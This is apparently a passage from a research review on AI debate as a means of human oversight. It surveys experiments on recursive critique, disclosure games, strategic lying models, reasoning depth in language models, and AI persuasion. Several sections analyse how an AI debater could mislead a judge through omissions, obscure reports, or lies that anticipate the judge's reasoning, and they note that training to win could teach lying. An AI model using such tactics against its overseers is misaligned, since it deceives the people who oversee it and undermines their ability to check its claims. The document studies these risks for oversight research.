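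Real debates can have branches and loops as well as simple chains. In *Empirical study on human evaluation of complex argumentation frameworks*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) compared people's judgements with several formal rules, using twelve sets of three to eight arguments, each with a diagram of the attacks. The two rules that predicted judgements best were grounded semantics and CF2 semantics, which treats loops of attacks differently. Grounded semantics is one of the simplest rules. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the remaining arguments. If every remaining argument has an attacker, it accepts none of them. Cramer and Guillaume report that some participants followed a simple strategy that closely matched grounded semantics.

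*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren) reports another experiment in which people also agreed with the formal theory in most cases. So people seem able to follow at least two stacked rebuttals, and sometimes more complicated patterns when they have a diagram. It is less clear how they would cope with a long transcript in which they had to work out for themselves which arguments attack which.

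The doubt that lingers after a refutation is a more immediate problem for debate. Rahwan and colleagues advise that persuasive software avoid raising an objection even when the software has a good reply. An honest debater cannot stop a dishonest opponent from raising objections, and each one might leave a little doubt even after a good answer. Nobody in these experiments faced a series of bad objections, so we do not know whether these doubts add up or whether people eventually stop trusting whoever keeps raising the objections.

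### Judging a critique of a critique

Judging criticism of an answer might be easier than judging the answer itself, because critics have already found the important steps. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether this advantage continues when people judge criticism of criticism.

They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data, and used 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some people answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others saw two such answers and wrote a critique of them. Others saw two answers and two critiques, and wrote a critique of the critiques. People at every level chose an answer to the original question, so the levels are easy to compare. Each cell below gives accuracy, average time and average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

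| Subject | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1%, 18.4 min, 3.1 | 58.1%, 17.0 min, 3.3 | 60.9%, 15.8 min, 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 66.3%, 14.6 min, 3.2 | 82.5%, 14.6 min, 3.9 | 90.6%, 15.5 min, 4.0 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6%, 17.8 min, 3.8 | 78.7%, 13.9 min, 4.0 | 84.4%, 10.3 min, 4.1 |
| Reasoning about figures | 65.0%, 16.7 min, 3.9 | 75.0%, 16.0 min, 4.2 | 79.7%, 15.0 min, 4.3 |
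| Civil service exam | 69.7%, 16.3 min, 3.8 | 84.4%, 15.5 min, 4.0 | 85.9%, 12.6 min, 4.0 |

Accuracy rose at each level in every subject, and people usually took less time. Wen and colleagues added another level for English and mathematics, in which people also saw two critiques of critiques. Accuracy rose again, to 67.2 percent in English and 93.8 percent in mathematics. People took about 14 minutes per question in both subjects, and their average confidence was 3.8 in English and 4.0 in mathematics.

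However, people at the later levels had more information as well as a different task. Someone who wrote a critique of critiques could read the question, two worked answers and two critiques. She could ignore the critiques and use the better answer as a hint. The largest gain in every subject came when people first saw other people's answers, and the gain from adding critiques was smaller. We would expect this pattern if most of the benefit came from the extra information.

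The times also leave out other people's earlier work. In English, the last person spent about 16 minutes on a question, but the two answers and two critiques had already taken about 71 minutes. Wen and colleagues therefore compared methods that took roughly equal effort. One critique of critiques requires five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the final judgement). With the same effort, three people could each critique the same two answers and then vote.

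| Subject | Vote of three critics | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|
| English reading | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Reasoning about figures | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The largest difference, in mathematics, is fewer than three questions out of 64. The extra level may help slightly, but these results are too close to show it.

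People at the later levels did more than count votes. In each subject, critiques of critiques were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the majority choice of the two earlier answers and two critiques. But the people who wrote them also had time to work on the question themselves, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether they gained by judging the critiques or by solving the problem with some help. A group that saw four worked answers instead of two answers and two critiques would have been a better comparison.

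Wen and colleagues also gave people answers and critiques from two Qwen language models, one much larger than the other. They chose questions that were hard for the participants and that the models sometimes got wrong. The last column adds the further level.

| Subject and model | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Further level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8%, 23.2 min, 2.2 | 53.1%, 22.9 min, 2.6 | 56.3%, 23.9 min, 3.2 | 54.7%, 16.6 min, 3.1 |
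| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8%, 23.2 min, 2.2 | 68.8%, 25.4 min, 3.4 | 70.3%, 21.3 min, 3.6 | 65.6%, 22.9 min, 3.5 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4%, 22.4 min, 3.2 | 59.4%, 17.6 min, 3.8 | 67.2%, 18.1 min, 3.8 | 64.1%, 16.5 min, 3.8 |
| English, larger model | 34.4%, 22.4 min, 3.2 | 67.2%, 16.6 min, 3.9 | 64.1%, 15.5 min, 3.9 | 71.9%, 16.9 min, 3.8 |

Here too, most of the gain came from seeing answers for the first time. In English with the larger model, accuracy almost doubled at that point. At the next level, accuracy fell in three of the four cases, while confidence hardly changed. The drops were between one and three questions out of 64, which is too small to prove that people had reached a limit, but they do not suggest that judging keeps getting easier with each level.

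People also improved less on the models' own judgements at the deeper level of critique. When they criticised the models' answers, they were 1.6 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than those answers. At the deeper level, they ranged from 0.8 points less accurate to 3.9 points more accurate than the models' critiques of critiques.

It would help to know how accurate people were when the answers or critiques in front of them disagreed, which Wen and colleagues report for AI judges. A Qwen model's critique reached the right answer 98 percent of the time when the two answers it saw were both correct, 56 percent when only one was, and 1 percent when neither was. Its overall accuracy therefore depended heavily on how often the earlier answers were both right. If people behave at all similarly, their average accuracy over all questions is a poor measure of how well they can settle a dispute,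 which is a debate judge's main task.

The critics in these experiments had no reason to mislead anyone and were free to agree with each other. A judge of their work could treat a weak critique as an honest mistake, which a debate judge cannot safely do.

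## What people infer from silence and selective evidence

In a debate, both debaters choose what to tell the judge and what to leave out. Economists study a simpler version of this problem in disclosure games, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. If everyone reasons perfectly, the listener treats silence as the worst possible news and so learns everything the speaker knows, but real listeners tend to treat silence as only mildly bad news.

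### Unravelling

Suppose a sender draws a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can either show it to a receiver or stay silent. The receiver then guesses the number. She earns more the closer she gets, while the sender earns more the higher she guesses.

If the receiver draws no conclusion from silence, she guesses 3, the average of the five numbers. A sender with a 4 or a 5 can do better by showing it. A receiver who takes this into account concludes that a silent sender has a 1, 2 or 3, and guesses 2. Now a sender with a 3 should show it too. That leaves 1 and 2, so a receiver who thinks one step further guesses 1.5, and a sender with a 2 should no longer hide it. After one more step the receiver guesses 1, because only a sender with a 1 has no reason to show it. Economists call this unravelling. It takes three steps with five numbers and about seven with a hundred, since each step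 roughly halves the range of numbers a silent sender might have.

If receivers stop reasoning early, senders can keep hiding bad news. When every receiver stops after one step and guesses 2, a sender with a 1 gains a point by staying silent. Suppose instead that three quarters of receivers trust the sender and guess 3, while the rest are sceptics who reason all the way to 1. A silent sender can then expect an average guess of 2.5, so senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and the average hidden number is 1.5. The trusting receivers guess 1.5 too high on average, and the sceptics guess 0.5 too low because they expect senders to behave as if every receiver were a sceptic.

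### Listeners who trust silence too much

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of this game. Participants played 45 rounds, changing partners and roles between rounds, according to *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* (Li and Schipper, 2020). Senders showed a 4 or a 5 about 95 percent of the time, a 3 more than 80 percent of the time, and a 2 only 43 percent of the time.

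Hiding a 2 was often sensible because many receivers guessed generously when the sender stayed silent. Jin and colleagues asked senders what they expected receivers to guess, and the senders' answers were accurate on average. The senders who withheld most were those who expected generous guesses.

*Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019), an experiment at the University of Nottingham with the same payoff formulas, gives more detail on the size of the error. Participants kept one role for 30 rounds and received no feedback. When the sender stayed silent, the hidden number averaged 1.85, but receivers guessed 2.29 on average. Their average guess lies between 3, the guess of someone who takes no steps of reasoning, and 2, the guess of someone who takes one.

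Sheth also asked receivers how often they thought senders showed each number. Receivers were about right for low numbers but underestimated how often senders showed middling and high ones. Even so, their estimates implied a guess of 1.99, so their actual guesses were more generous than their own beliefs justified. In *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, Guan (2024) similarly found that people made errors both about the persuader's strategy and in working out probabilities. The two kinds of error were about equally large and mostly unrelated. Teaching judges to be more suspicious might therefore leave much of their error uncorrected.

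Repeated feedback made Jin and colleagues' receivers more sceptical and moved play somewhat closer to full disclosure. Sheth's receivers improved a little even without feedback, lowering their guesses by about half a point over the 30 rounds. But a judge in an AI debate would seldom find out whether her verdict was right, except on practice questions with known answers.

### Films without reviews

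Studios usually show a new film to critics before its release, but sometimes they withhold it. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) uses these decisions to study unravelling outside the laboratory. If filmgoers fully reasoned through why a studio would withhold a film, they would expect any film without reviews to be of the lowest quality, and studios would withhold almost none.

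Brown and colleagues collected data on all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 US theatres from 2000 to 2009, including 163 that studios had withheld from critics. Once reviewed, the withheld films ranked about 32 percentile points lower than the others on average, so withholding a film was a sign of lower quality. Yet the withheld films earned roughly 20 to 30 percent more in the United States than films critics had seen in advance, after controlling for critics' ratings, budget, advertising, number of theatres, genre and the fame of the actors.

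This doesn't prove that hiding a film from critics raises its revenue, because studios choose which films to hide and may pick the ones that stand to gain most. Brown and colleagues doubt, for example, that a film the critics loved would have earned more without reviews. The difference was also too small to distinguish from chance in 2000–2005, and most of the evidence comes from 2006–2009.

Two other findings make it more likely that audiences were too trusting. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), a companion paper, Brown and colleagues report signs that audiences left these films disappointed, as we would expect if they had overestimated them when buying tickets. An earlier version of the paper, based on 856 films, found no extra revenue abroad or from DVDs, when most customers could probably have read the reviews. It also estimated that filmgoers took one or two steps of reasoning,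 much like players in laboratory games.

The studios' behaviour is harder to explain, because if audiences were so trusting, studios could have withheld far more than one film in nine from critics. They seem to have overestimated how suspicious filmgoers were. The share withheld rose from about 6 percent in 2000–2005 to 18 percent in 2006–2009, and Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning how little audiences infer. An AI debater trained on its wins and losses could learn the same about judges much faster.

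### Vague statements

Speakers can usually avoid both complete openness and silence by saying something true that leaves room for a flattering reading. Li and Schipper studied this with 372 participants at the University of California, Davis. A seller knew the quality of a product, from 1 to 4, and could name any set of qualities that included the true one. The buyer then chose how many units to buy, and did best when that number matched the quality. The seller wanted to sell as many as possible.

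A buyer who hears the vaguest message, "1, 2, 3 or 4", has to reason through every more precise message the seller could have sent.

| Message | What the buyer has to realise | Level in Li and Schipper's count |
|---|---|---|
| "4" | The quality is 4, since the seller cannot lie | 1 |
| "3 or 4" | A seller with a 4 would have said "4" | 3 |
| "2, 3 or 4" | A seller with a 3 would have said "3 or 4" | 5 |
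| "1, 2, 3 or 4" | A seller with a 2 would have said "2, 3 or 4" | 7 |

The seller reasons at the even levels and has to anticipate each of these inferences. A buyer at level 7 has drawn only three conclusions from what the seller left out, even though level 7 sounds far beyond anything in the guessing game.

In the sessions that used four qualities throughout, 57 percent of buyers made first choices that fitted level 7. Over all 30 rounds, 62 percent of participants made choices that fitted it at least 87 percent of the time when they were buyers. These figures probably overstate how far people reasoned, because Li and Schipper assign each choice the highest level it fits. A buyer who hears "4" and buys four units counts as level 7, even if she simply believed the seller. A buyer could also match level 7 every time by assuming the lowest quality that the message allows, which takes suspicion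 but no thought about what the seller expects.

Between 59 and 99 percent of buyers' choices matched the theory, depending on the kind of message, and the share fell as messages became vaguer. Overall, the seller sent the predicted kind of message and the buyer interpreted it correctly in 76 percent of rounds, compared with 12 percent if both had chosen at random. This is better than we might expect from the experiments on silence. Buyers could work out the true quality from the payoff they saw after every round. Everyone also took turns as a seller, which may have made the seller's motives easier to see.

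People improved with practice, but only at the version of the game they had practised. Full disclosure rose from 68 percent in the first 15 rounds to 84 percent in the last 15. Other participants spent their first 15 rounds on a simpler version with two qualities, then switched to the version with four. Their rate of full disclosure after the switch was 69 percent, about the same as that of beginners. A judge who learns to see through omissions in short, simple debates may have to learn again in complicated ones.

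Assuming the worst works only if the listener can tell what the worst is. *Communication with evidence in the lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) compared games that differed in which senders wanted to pass for which others. In a shop, every seller wants to seem to have a better product, so a buyer can take a vague claim to mean the worst product it could describe. But suppose that a sender with a red card wants the receiver to think it is blue, and one with a blue card wants her to think it is red. If the sender says "red or blue", the receiver has no reason to suspect one colour more than the other.

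An earlier summary of this research, *An experimental investigation of communication with evidence*, reports that receivers did better in games without such circles and when messages were precise. In those games they also tended to distrust vague messages, more so with experience. Debate has an advantage here if each debater has a fixed side, because the judge then knows which side an omission is likely to favor. If debaters can choose or change their answers, she may have to work out what each one wants her to believe.

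Precise evidence can also mislead. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which a researcher with private information could influence which sample an evaluator saw before the evaluator decided whether to approve the research. Evaluators departed significantly from the theory's predictions, and the researcher always gained from being able to manipulate the selection. A judge who checks all the figures a debater cites could be misled in the same way if she doesn't ask how the debater chose them.

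### Adding an opponent

Debate might avoid these problems by giving the judge a second speaker. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a sophisticated listener who knows what the parties want may not need competition between them, since she can draw the right conclusions from one speaker's silence. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough for her to reach the right conclusions, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

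The number game shows why opposition matters. Suppose two speakers know the number, and one wants a high guess while the other wants a low one. The listener is naive and guesses 3 whenever nobody speaks. The first speaker will show the number if it is 4 or 5, and the second will show it if it is 1 or 2. If it is 3, neither has anything to gain by showing it, and the listener's guess is right anyway. She therefore always guesses correctly without any strategic reasoning.

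If both speakers want the listener to guess high, the second speaker gives her no extra information. When the number is 1 or 2, both stay silent and she guesses 3. Her guesses are off by an average of 0.6 across the five numbers.

The opponent must also know the facts and be able to show them. If the speaker who wants a low guess knows the number only half the time, the listener's average error is 0.3, half the error with no opponent. Time limits can cause trouble even when both speakers know everything. In Kovařík and Carey's example, an honest debater had time to reveal only five of ten facts.

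Most laboratory tests of competition have studied a different kind of rivalry. In Sheth's second set of sessions, each receiver faced two senders, each with a separate number. The receiver guessed both numbers and named the sender she preferred. A computer then chose one sender to be paid, with a 75 percent chance of choosing the one she preferred. Across both sets of sessions, 173 people took part.

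| | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who showed a 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Senders who showed a 3 | 71% | 85% |
| Senders who showed a 4 | 91% | 98% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess about a hidden number | 2.29 | 2.23 |

Competition made senders reveal their numbers more often, but receivers' guesses about the hidden numbers hardly changed. Because those numbers were now lower, receivers overestimated them by 0.62 instead of 0.44. Receivers nearly always preferred a sender who had shown a number, but seeing that number beside another sender's blank message didn't make them more suspicious of the blank, contrary to what Sheth had expected.

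Receivers still earned more under competition, because they faced fewer silent senders and could avoid the silent ones. If we ignore their ability to choose between senders, the gain is smaller and only marginally significant.

Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*. In their experiment, buyers bid for goods after sellers had decided what to report. Competition again led sellers to disclose more, but it also made buyers more naive, which cancelled out the benefit. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to change how buyers behaved. Penczynski and colleagues compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when they feel safer. They suggest that buyers stopped being sceptical because they thought competition would protect them.

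Each of Sheth's senders wanted their own number to seem high, and neither could reveal the other's, so the experiment does not test the case in which Milgrom and Roberts expect competition to help a naive listener. A debater who wants the judge to reject the opponent's answer has a much stronger reason to reveal what the opponent left out. But the buyers' complacency could carry over to debate. A judge who knows that an opponent is present may assume that the opponent has caught every false or misleading claim, and a liar can exploit that assumption by picking claims that opponents tend to miss.

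### Differences from AI debate

In all these experiments, what the speaker showed was true. An AI debater can invent a source or misstate a calculation, so the judge has to decide whether to believe its claims as well as what to infer from its omissions. Suspicion of silence could then backfire, because a debater who wants to avoid looking evasive could make something up or bury the gap under irrelevant detail, whereas a speaker in a disclosure game has to reveal something true.

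Li and Schipper describe a related experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which senders had to disclose their information but could choose how complicated to make their reports. Many chose complicated reports and profited from them. Receivers understood why the senders did this but were apparently too confident that they could read the reports correctly. A judge may likewise know that a debater is being obscure on purpose and still misjudge the argument.

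Li and Schipper point out that a buyer can infer something from silence only if she is aware of what the seller might know. In an experiment, they found some support for the prediction that unravelling fails without this awareness. They also describe earlier market experiments in which disclosure remained incomplete when buyers didn't know what sellers could disclose. The receiver in Sheth's game knows that the sender has one of five numbers, but a judge hearing a debate about a company's accounts may not know which documents exist, whether the debaters have read them, or what they could contain.

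However, Farina and Leccese (2025) found that senders revealed more unfavourable information when they had two attributes to report instead of one. Debates usually involve many more than two attributes, and debaters can't disclose everything within a word limit.

Debaters can also help the judge notice what an opponent leaves out. Senders in these games could not comment on each other's silence, so the receiver had to notice and interpret it alone. In a debate, Bob can point out that Alice has not mentioned the cost of flights to Alaska and give the price himself. The judge then only has to check the price and decide how much it matters.

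## When the debaters reason more deeply than the judge

Even if a judge has learned to correct for a debater's bias, a debater who expects the correction can mislead the judge. Conradie and colleagues analyze this problem one level of reasoning at a time, first for a single speaker and then for two.

### One speaker

In their model, a speaker knows the true state of the world and a listener does not. The speaker reports a state, which may be false, and wants the listener to believe that the true state belongs to a certain group. An unstrategic speaker tells the truth if it does and otherwise lies in a predictable way, as the Assyrian kings did when they reported a burnt field as a conquest.

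Conradie and colleagues borrow an example from the economists Glazer and Rubinstein, restated here with lamps. Three lamps are each on (1) or off (0), so 110 means only the third is off. The speaker, Pro, wants the listener to believe that exactly one lamp is on. When this is false, Pro follows fixed rules that change one lamp at a time in its report until the report shows exactly one lamp on. From 110, the rules lead to 111, then 101, then 100.

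| True state | Pro's habitual report |
|---|---|
| 100, 101, 110 or 111 | 100 |
| 010 or 011 | 010 |
| 001 or 000 | 001 |

Suppose the true state is 110. Pro reports 100, and a naive listener believes it. A listener who knows Pro's habits works backwards from the report and concludes that the true state is 100, 101, 110 or 111. Her list includes the true state, and only one of the four states suits Pro.

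If Pro expects the listener to work backwards, Pro does better to report 010. She then concludes that the true state is 010 or 011. One of these states suits Pro, but neither is the true one, so the correction that worked against an unstrategic speaker has misled her.

A listener who reasons one step further realises that Pro would report 010 or 001 whatever the truth was, so the report doesn't mislead her, but she learns nothing about the truth from it. Conradie and colleagues likewise conclude that, in the general model, a listener who knows that the speaker is strategic cannot infer the true state without some further assumption, unless no report could have helped the speaker.

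They illustrate this with the story of a small textile trader in Amsterdam around 1950. A director of his bank unexpectedly invited him to lunch and asked his opinion of the economic climate. Over dessert, the director mentioned that one of the trader's important customers was doing very well. According to Conradie and colleagues, an ordinary trader would have believed this. Banks like to seem well informed, so a banker who asks for advice appears to be speaking against his own interest, which makes the rest of what he says more credible.

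This trader wondered instead why a director would go to so much trouble over him. He left before the coffee, found a telephone booth and stopped all deliveries to the customer, which went bankrupt two weeks later. The bank was the customer's main creditor and had first claim on its stock.

The trader also assumed that people make expensive efforts only to plant beliefs that matter to them. In Halpern's similar reading of the biblical account of King David, its author openly reports scandals such as David's affair with Bathsheba, which encourages readers to think that nothing worse is missing. But a judge who became suspicious whenever a debater conceded a point would also penalise honest debaters. An opponent at the lunch could have told the trader how much the customer owed the bank, so that he didn't have to guess.

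### Two speakers

A second speaker, Con, now joins and wins if the judge believes that the number of lamps on is not one. Con also has habits. When the truth is 100 it reports 000, when the truth is 010 it reports 110, and when the truth is 001 it reports 011. The judge hears one report from each side and knows both sets of habits.

If both speakers follow their habits, each true state produces a different pair of reports, so the judge can always identify it. When Pro reports 100 and Con reports 110, for example, the truth must be 110, because Con would have reported 000 if the truth had been 100.

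Con can exploit this reasoning if it expects Pro to behave as usual. Suppose the truth is 100, which Pro reports. The judge would see through Con's habitual lie, 000, so Con reports 110 instead. The judge reasons as before, concludes that the truth is 110, and rules for Con.

Pro can use the same trick. If the truth is 110 and Con reports it, Pro reports 010, and the judge concludes that the truth is 010. The trick fails only when the truth is 101 or 111, because Con never reports either as a habitual lie, so nothing Pro reports can make the judge doubt them.

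When both speakers plan like this, and each assumes that the other does not, the side in the right tells the truth because it expects the truth to win. The side in the wrong plans for the other to tell the truth. Conradie and colleagues show that the side in the wrong then wins every time, provided that it always has a suitable lie. In the lamp example, it has one in six of the eight states. The table assumes that a speaker with no successful lie falls back on its habit.

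| Who plans around the other's habits | States in which the judge picks the right winner |
|---|---|
| Neither speaker | 8 of 8 |
| Only Con | 5 of 8 |
| Only Pro | 5 of 8 |
| Both, each assuming the other does not | 2 of 8 |

A speaker who anticipates the other's lie can win by lying too. Suppose the truth is 010, and Con expects Pro to say so. Con reports 011, which would beat the true report. Pro foresees this and reports 001, and the judge concludes that the truth is 001. Pro wins, as it should, but the judge is wrong about which lamp is on. Under these rules, training debaters to win would teach them to lie even when they are on the right side.

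If each speaker knows that the other is strategic, their reports no longer depend on the truth. Conradie and colleagues solve one such game, in which each speaker has three possible reports and does best to choose at random between two of them. Neither speaker has an advantage, and the judge's verdict is unrelated to the true state.

The judge in these examples never suspects a plan. She might notice one if the two reports did not fit together, as when Pro reports 010 and Con reports 000. Of the 15 possible pairs of reports in the lamp example, seven match no possible state. Conradie and colleagues point out that dividing the states evenly between the two sides gives the judge the best chance of catching such mismatches. With four states on each side, eight of 16 pairs would be impossible. But all the successful lies above produce pairs that match a possible state, so checking for mismatches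 catches only debaters who plan badly.

### Checks and rebuttals

These results do not refute AI debate, because in the model the speakers cannot answer each other and the judge cannot look at the lamps. If she could look at even one, planning ahead would no longer help the liar. When the truth is 100 and the reports are 100 and 110, the speakers disagree only about the second lamp, and looking at it would show that Con's report is false. Whenever one speaker tells the truth, checking any disputed lamp will show that the other's report is false. The model better describes debates in which the judge can only compare what each side says with what she would expect it to say.

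At the opposite extreme, Kovařík and Carey assume debaters who play perfectly, with no limit on their depth of reasoning, but who can only reveal true features of the world to a naive judge. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies, arguing that an opponent could point one out and the judge could then check it and penalise the liar.

The true answer provably wins whenever it depends on no more features than one debater has time to reveal, because the honest debater can then show the judge everything relevant, whatever the opponent does. Even a naive judge will therefore reach the true answer, however deeply the debaters reason.

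In a debate that is too short, perfect debaters can mislead the judge without disagreeing. The debaters in this model answer with a number between 0 and 1 and earn more the closer their answer is to the judge's final belief, compared with their opponent's. If one debater wants a high estimate and speaks first, the final belief after N rounds is

max min max min … (the judge's estimate),

where each "max" is that debater's choice of a feature to reveal, each "min" is the opponent's, and each appears N times. Both debaters can calculate this value before they answer.

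In the earlier example, ten features all equal 1, and five rounds leave the judge's estimate at 1/32. Both debaters can foresee this, so they do best to answer 1/32, even though they know the correct answer is 1. They agree from the start, so the judge sees no dispute that would make her suspect something is wrong.

The gap in reasoning depth between debaters and judge therefore matters much less when an honest debater can show the judge the deciding facts. Most real questions probably fall between the two models. A judge can check a quotation or a sum but has to take other claims on trust, and those are the claims where a debater could gain by anticipating how she will reason.

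### How deeply language models reason

Researchers have measured the strategic depth of language models with many of the games they use for people. The results depend heavily on the age of the model. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 15 games in which two players choose at the same time from a small table of payoffs. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024. The six models' average levels ranged from 0.7 to 1.1 in the level-k model and from 0.4 to 1.2 in the cognitive hierarchy model.

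Showing the models the results of earlier rounds raised all six averages, two of them to about 1.5 in the level-k model. Letting each model first discuss the game with a copy of itself lowered five of the six averages.

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) compares three models that answer directly with three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. The oldest of the six, GPT-4, dates from 2023, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. The table gives each one's average number of reasoning steps, as estimated with the cognitive hierarchy model. The first three columns are for versions of Nagel's guessing game with different multipliers, and the last is for the 16 games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford.

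| Player | Two thirds | One half | Four thirds | 16 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | – |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| People | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The estimate of 0 for people in the two-thirds game is imprecise, with a confidence interval that reaches 1.1. Even so, the best reasoning models took more steps than people did in most of these games. In the 11–20 game, however, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched or exceeded the students in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment.

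These games were not designed to measure deep reasoning. In some games, players at different levels make the same choice. Suppose two players divide a pile of objects and get nothing if they both claim the same one. The best response to any claim is to claim everything else, and the best response to that is the original claim, so a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) introduces four games that avoid this problem up to level 9 or 10. One combines the 11–20 game with a ring of five players. Each player asks for an amount from 1 to 20 and receives it. She gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly three less than the neighbour on her left, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly seven more than the neighbour on her right. The best requests for levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17,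 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that kept subtracting three would go wrong at level 4.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. These models are less than a year old, but developers have since released stronger ones. In one version of the test, the models received a description of their opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and had to reason one step beyond it. In the other, they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past choices. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models when those choices contained little randomness.

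| Game | Told the opponent's level | Inferred it from past choices |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 game with new payoffs | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring version of the 11–20 game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Two players demand shares of a sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Sonnet 4.6 always has the lowest figure in the middle column, but its answer was within one level of the right one at least 91 percent of the time. Beyond level 4 it tended to stop one step early, although it calculated the individual steps correctly. The other three models were right at least 71 percent of the time in every game when they knew the opponent's level. People's limit of one to three steps does not apply to current models on tasks like these.

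Inferring the level was much harder in some games. The models had particular trouble with opponents who did not think strategically at all. They often recognised such an opponent but still reasoned several steps too far. An AI debater with this weakness might prepare for suspicions that a naive judge would never have, and do worse than a debater with a simpler plan.

### Reasoning or recall

High scores in famous games may reflect memory, since textbooks and papers that explain them are probably in the training data. Kader and Lee suggest this explains why the models did so badly when the multiplier was four thirds. Most published versions use a multiplier below 1, so the reasoning leads down towards 0, but with four thirds it leads up towards 100. GPT-4 also fell from 2.4 steps to 0.6 when the multiplier changed from two thirds to one half, although the reasoning is the same.

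The result for four thirds is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also do badly in that version and the models may have learned people's difficulties along with their solutions.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, makes a stronger case for recall, based on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model family. In the two-thirds game, the largest model guessed 44.44 almost every time, even when Teo raised the temperature to make its answers more random. Human guesses are spread over several levels.

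Teo also used a game in which four players repeatedly decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. A player always earns more by keeping the tokens, and people's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round. The models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, which is sensible, but in nearly every test it also kept contributing in the known final round. Teo concludes that the models recognise a type of game and retrieve a suitable response without working through the details. But the models were small and old, and Teo notes that larger ones in another study stopped cooperating in the last round.

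Zhang and Sarkar describe two other studies from 2026 that support the recall view. Nie and colleagues found that models did much worse in games with randomly generated payoffs than in well-known games. Georgousis and colleagues found that models kept playing the standard strategy after changes to the payoffs had made it wrong.

Zhang and Sarkar's results are hard to explain by recall alone. Their ring game was new, and they changed the 11–20 game so that the published solution no longer worked. Three of the four models still usually reached the right level. But a model that knows its opponent's level only has to repeat one calculation the right number of times. A debater facing an unfamiliar judge has to work out how the judge thinks, which is closer to the task on which the models' accuracy sometimes fell below 3 percent.

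The models' written reasoning suggests that considering the opponent's thinking helps. When a model had to infer the level and wrote that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice, it was right 21 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the model. Otherwise it was right 10 to 19 percent of the time. The models made such remarks in only 6 to 66 percent of trials, so they don't always reason about other minds even when it would help. They may also have made them less often in harder trials, which would explain part of the difference in accuracy.

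A debater that only recalls what it learned in training can still fool a judge, without thinking about the judge at all, if it has learned a habit that works on that kind of judge. The difference between recalling a strategy and working one out matters more when the judge changes, because a debater that works out its strategy can adapt, while one that relies on a learned habit may fail.

People may already expect AI systems to be strategic. Teo (2026), in the essay *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which people chose significantly lower numbers in a guessing game against language models than against other people. If judges also expect AI debaters to be strategic, they might be more alert to a debater's motives than the usual estimates of human reasoning depth suggest.

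### Persuasion through quantity

AI systems can also persuade people without an elaborate plan. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems came from four companies and included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

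Hackenburg and colleagues ran a tournament to find the most persuasive of 1,154 members of the public, and recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI systems did.

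| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

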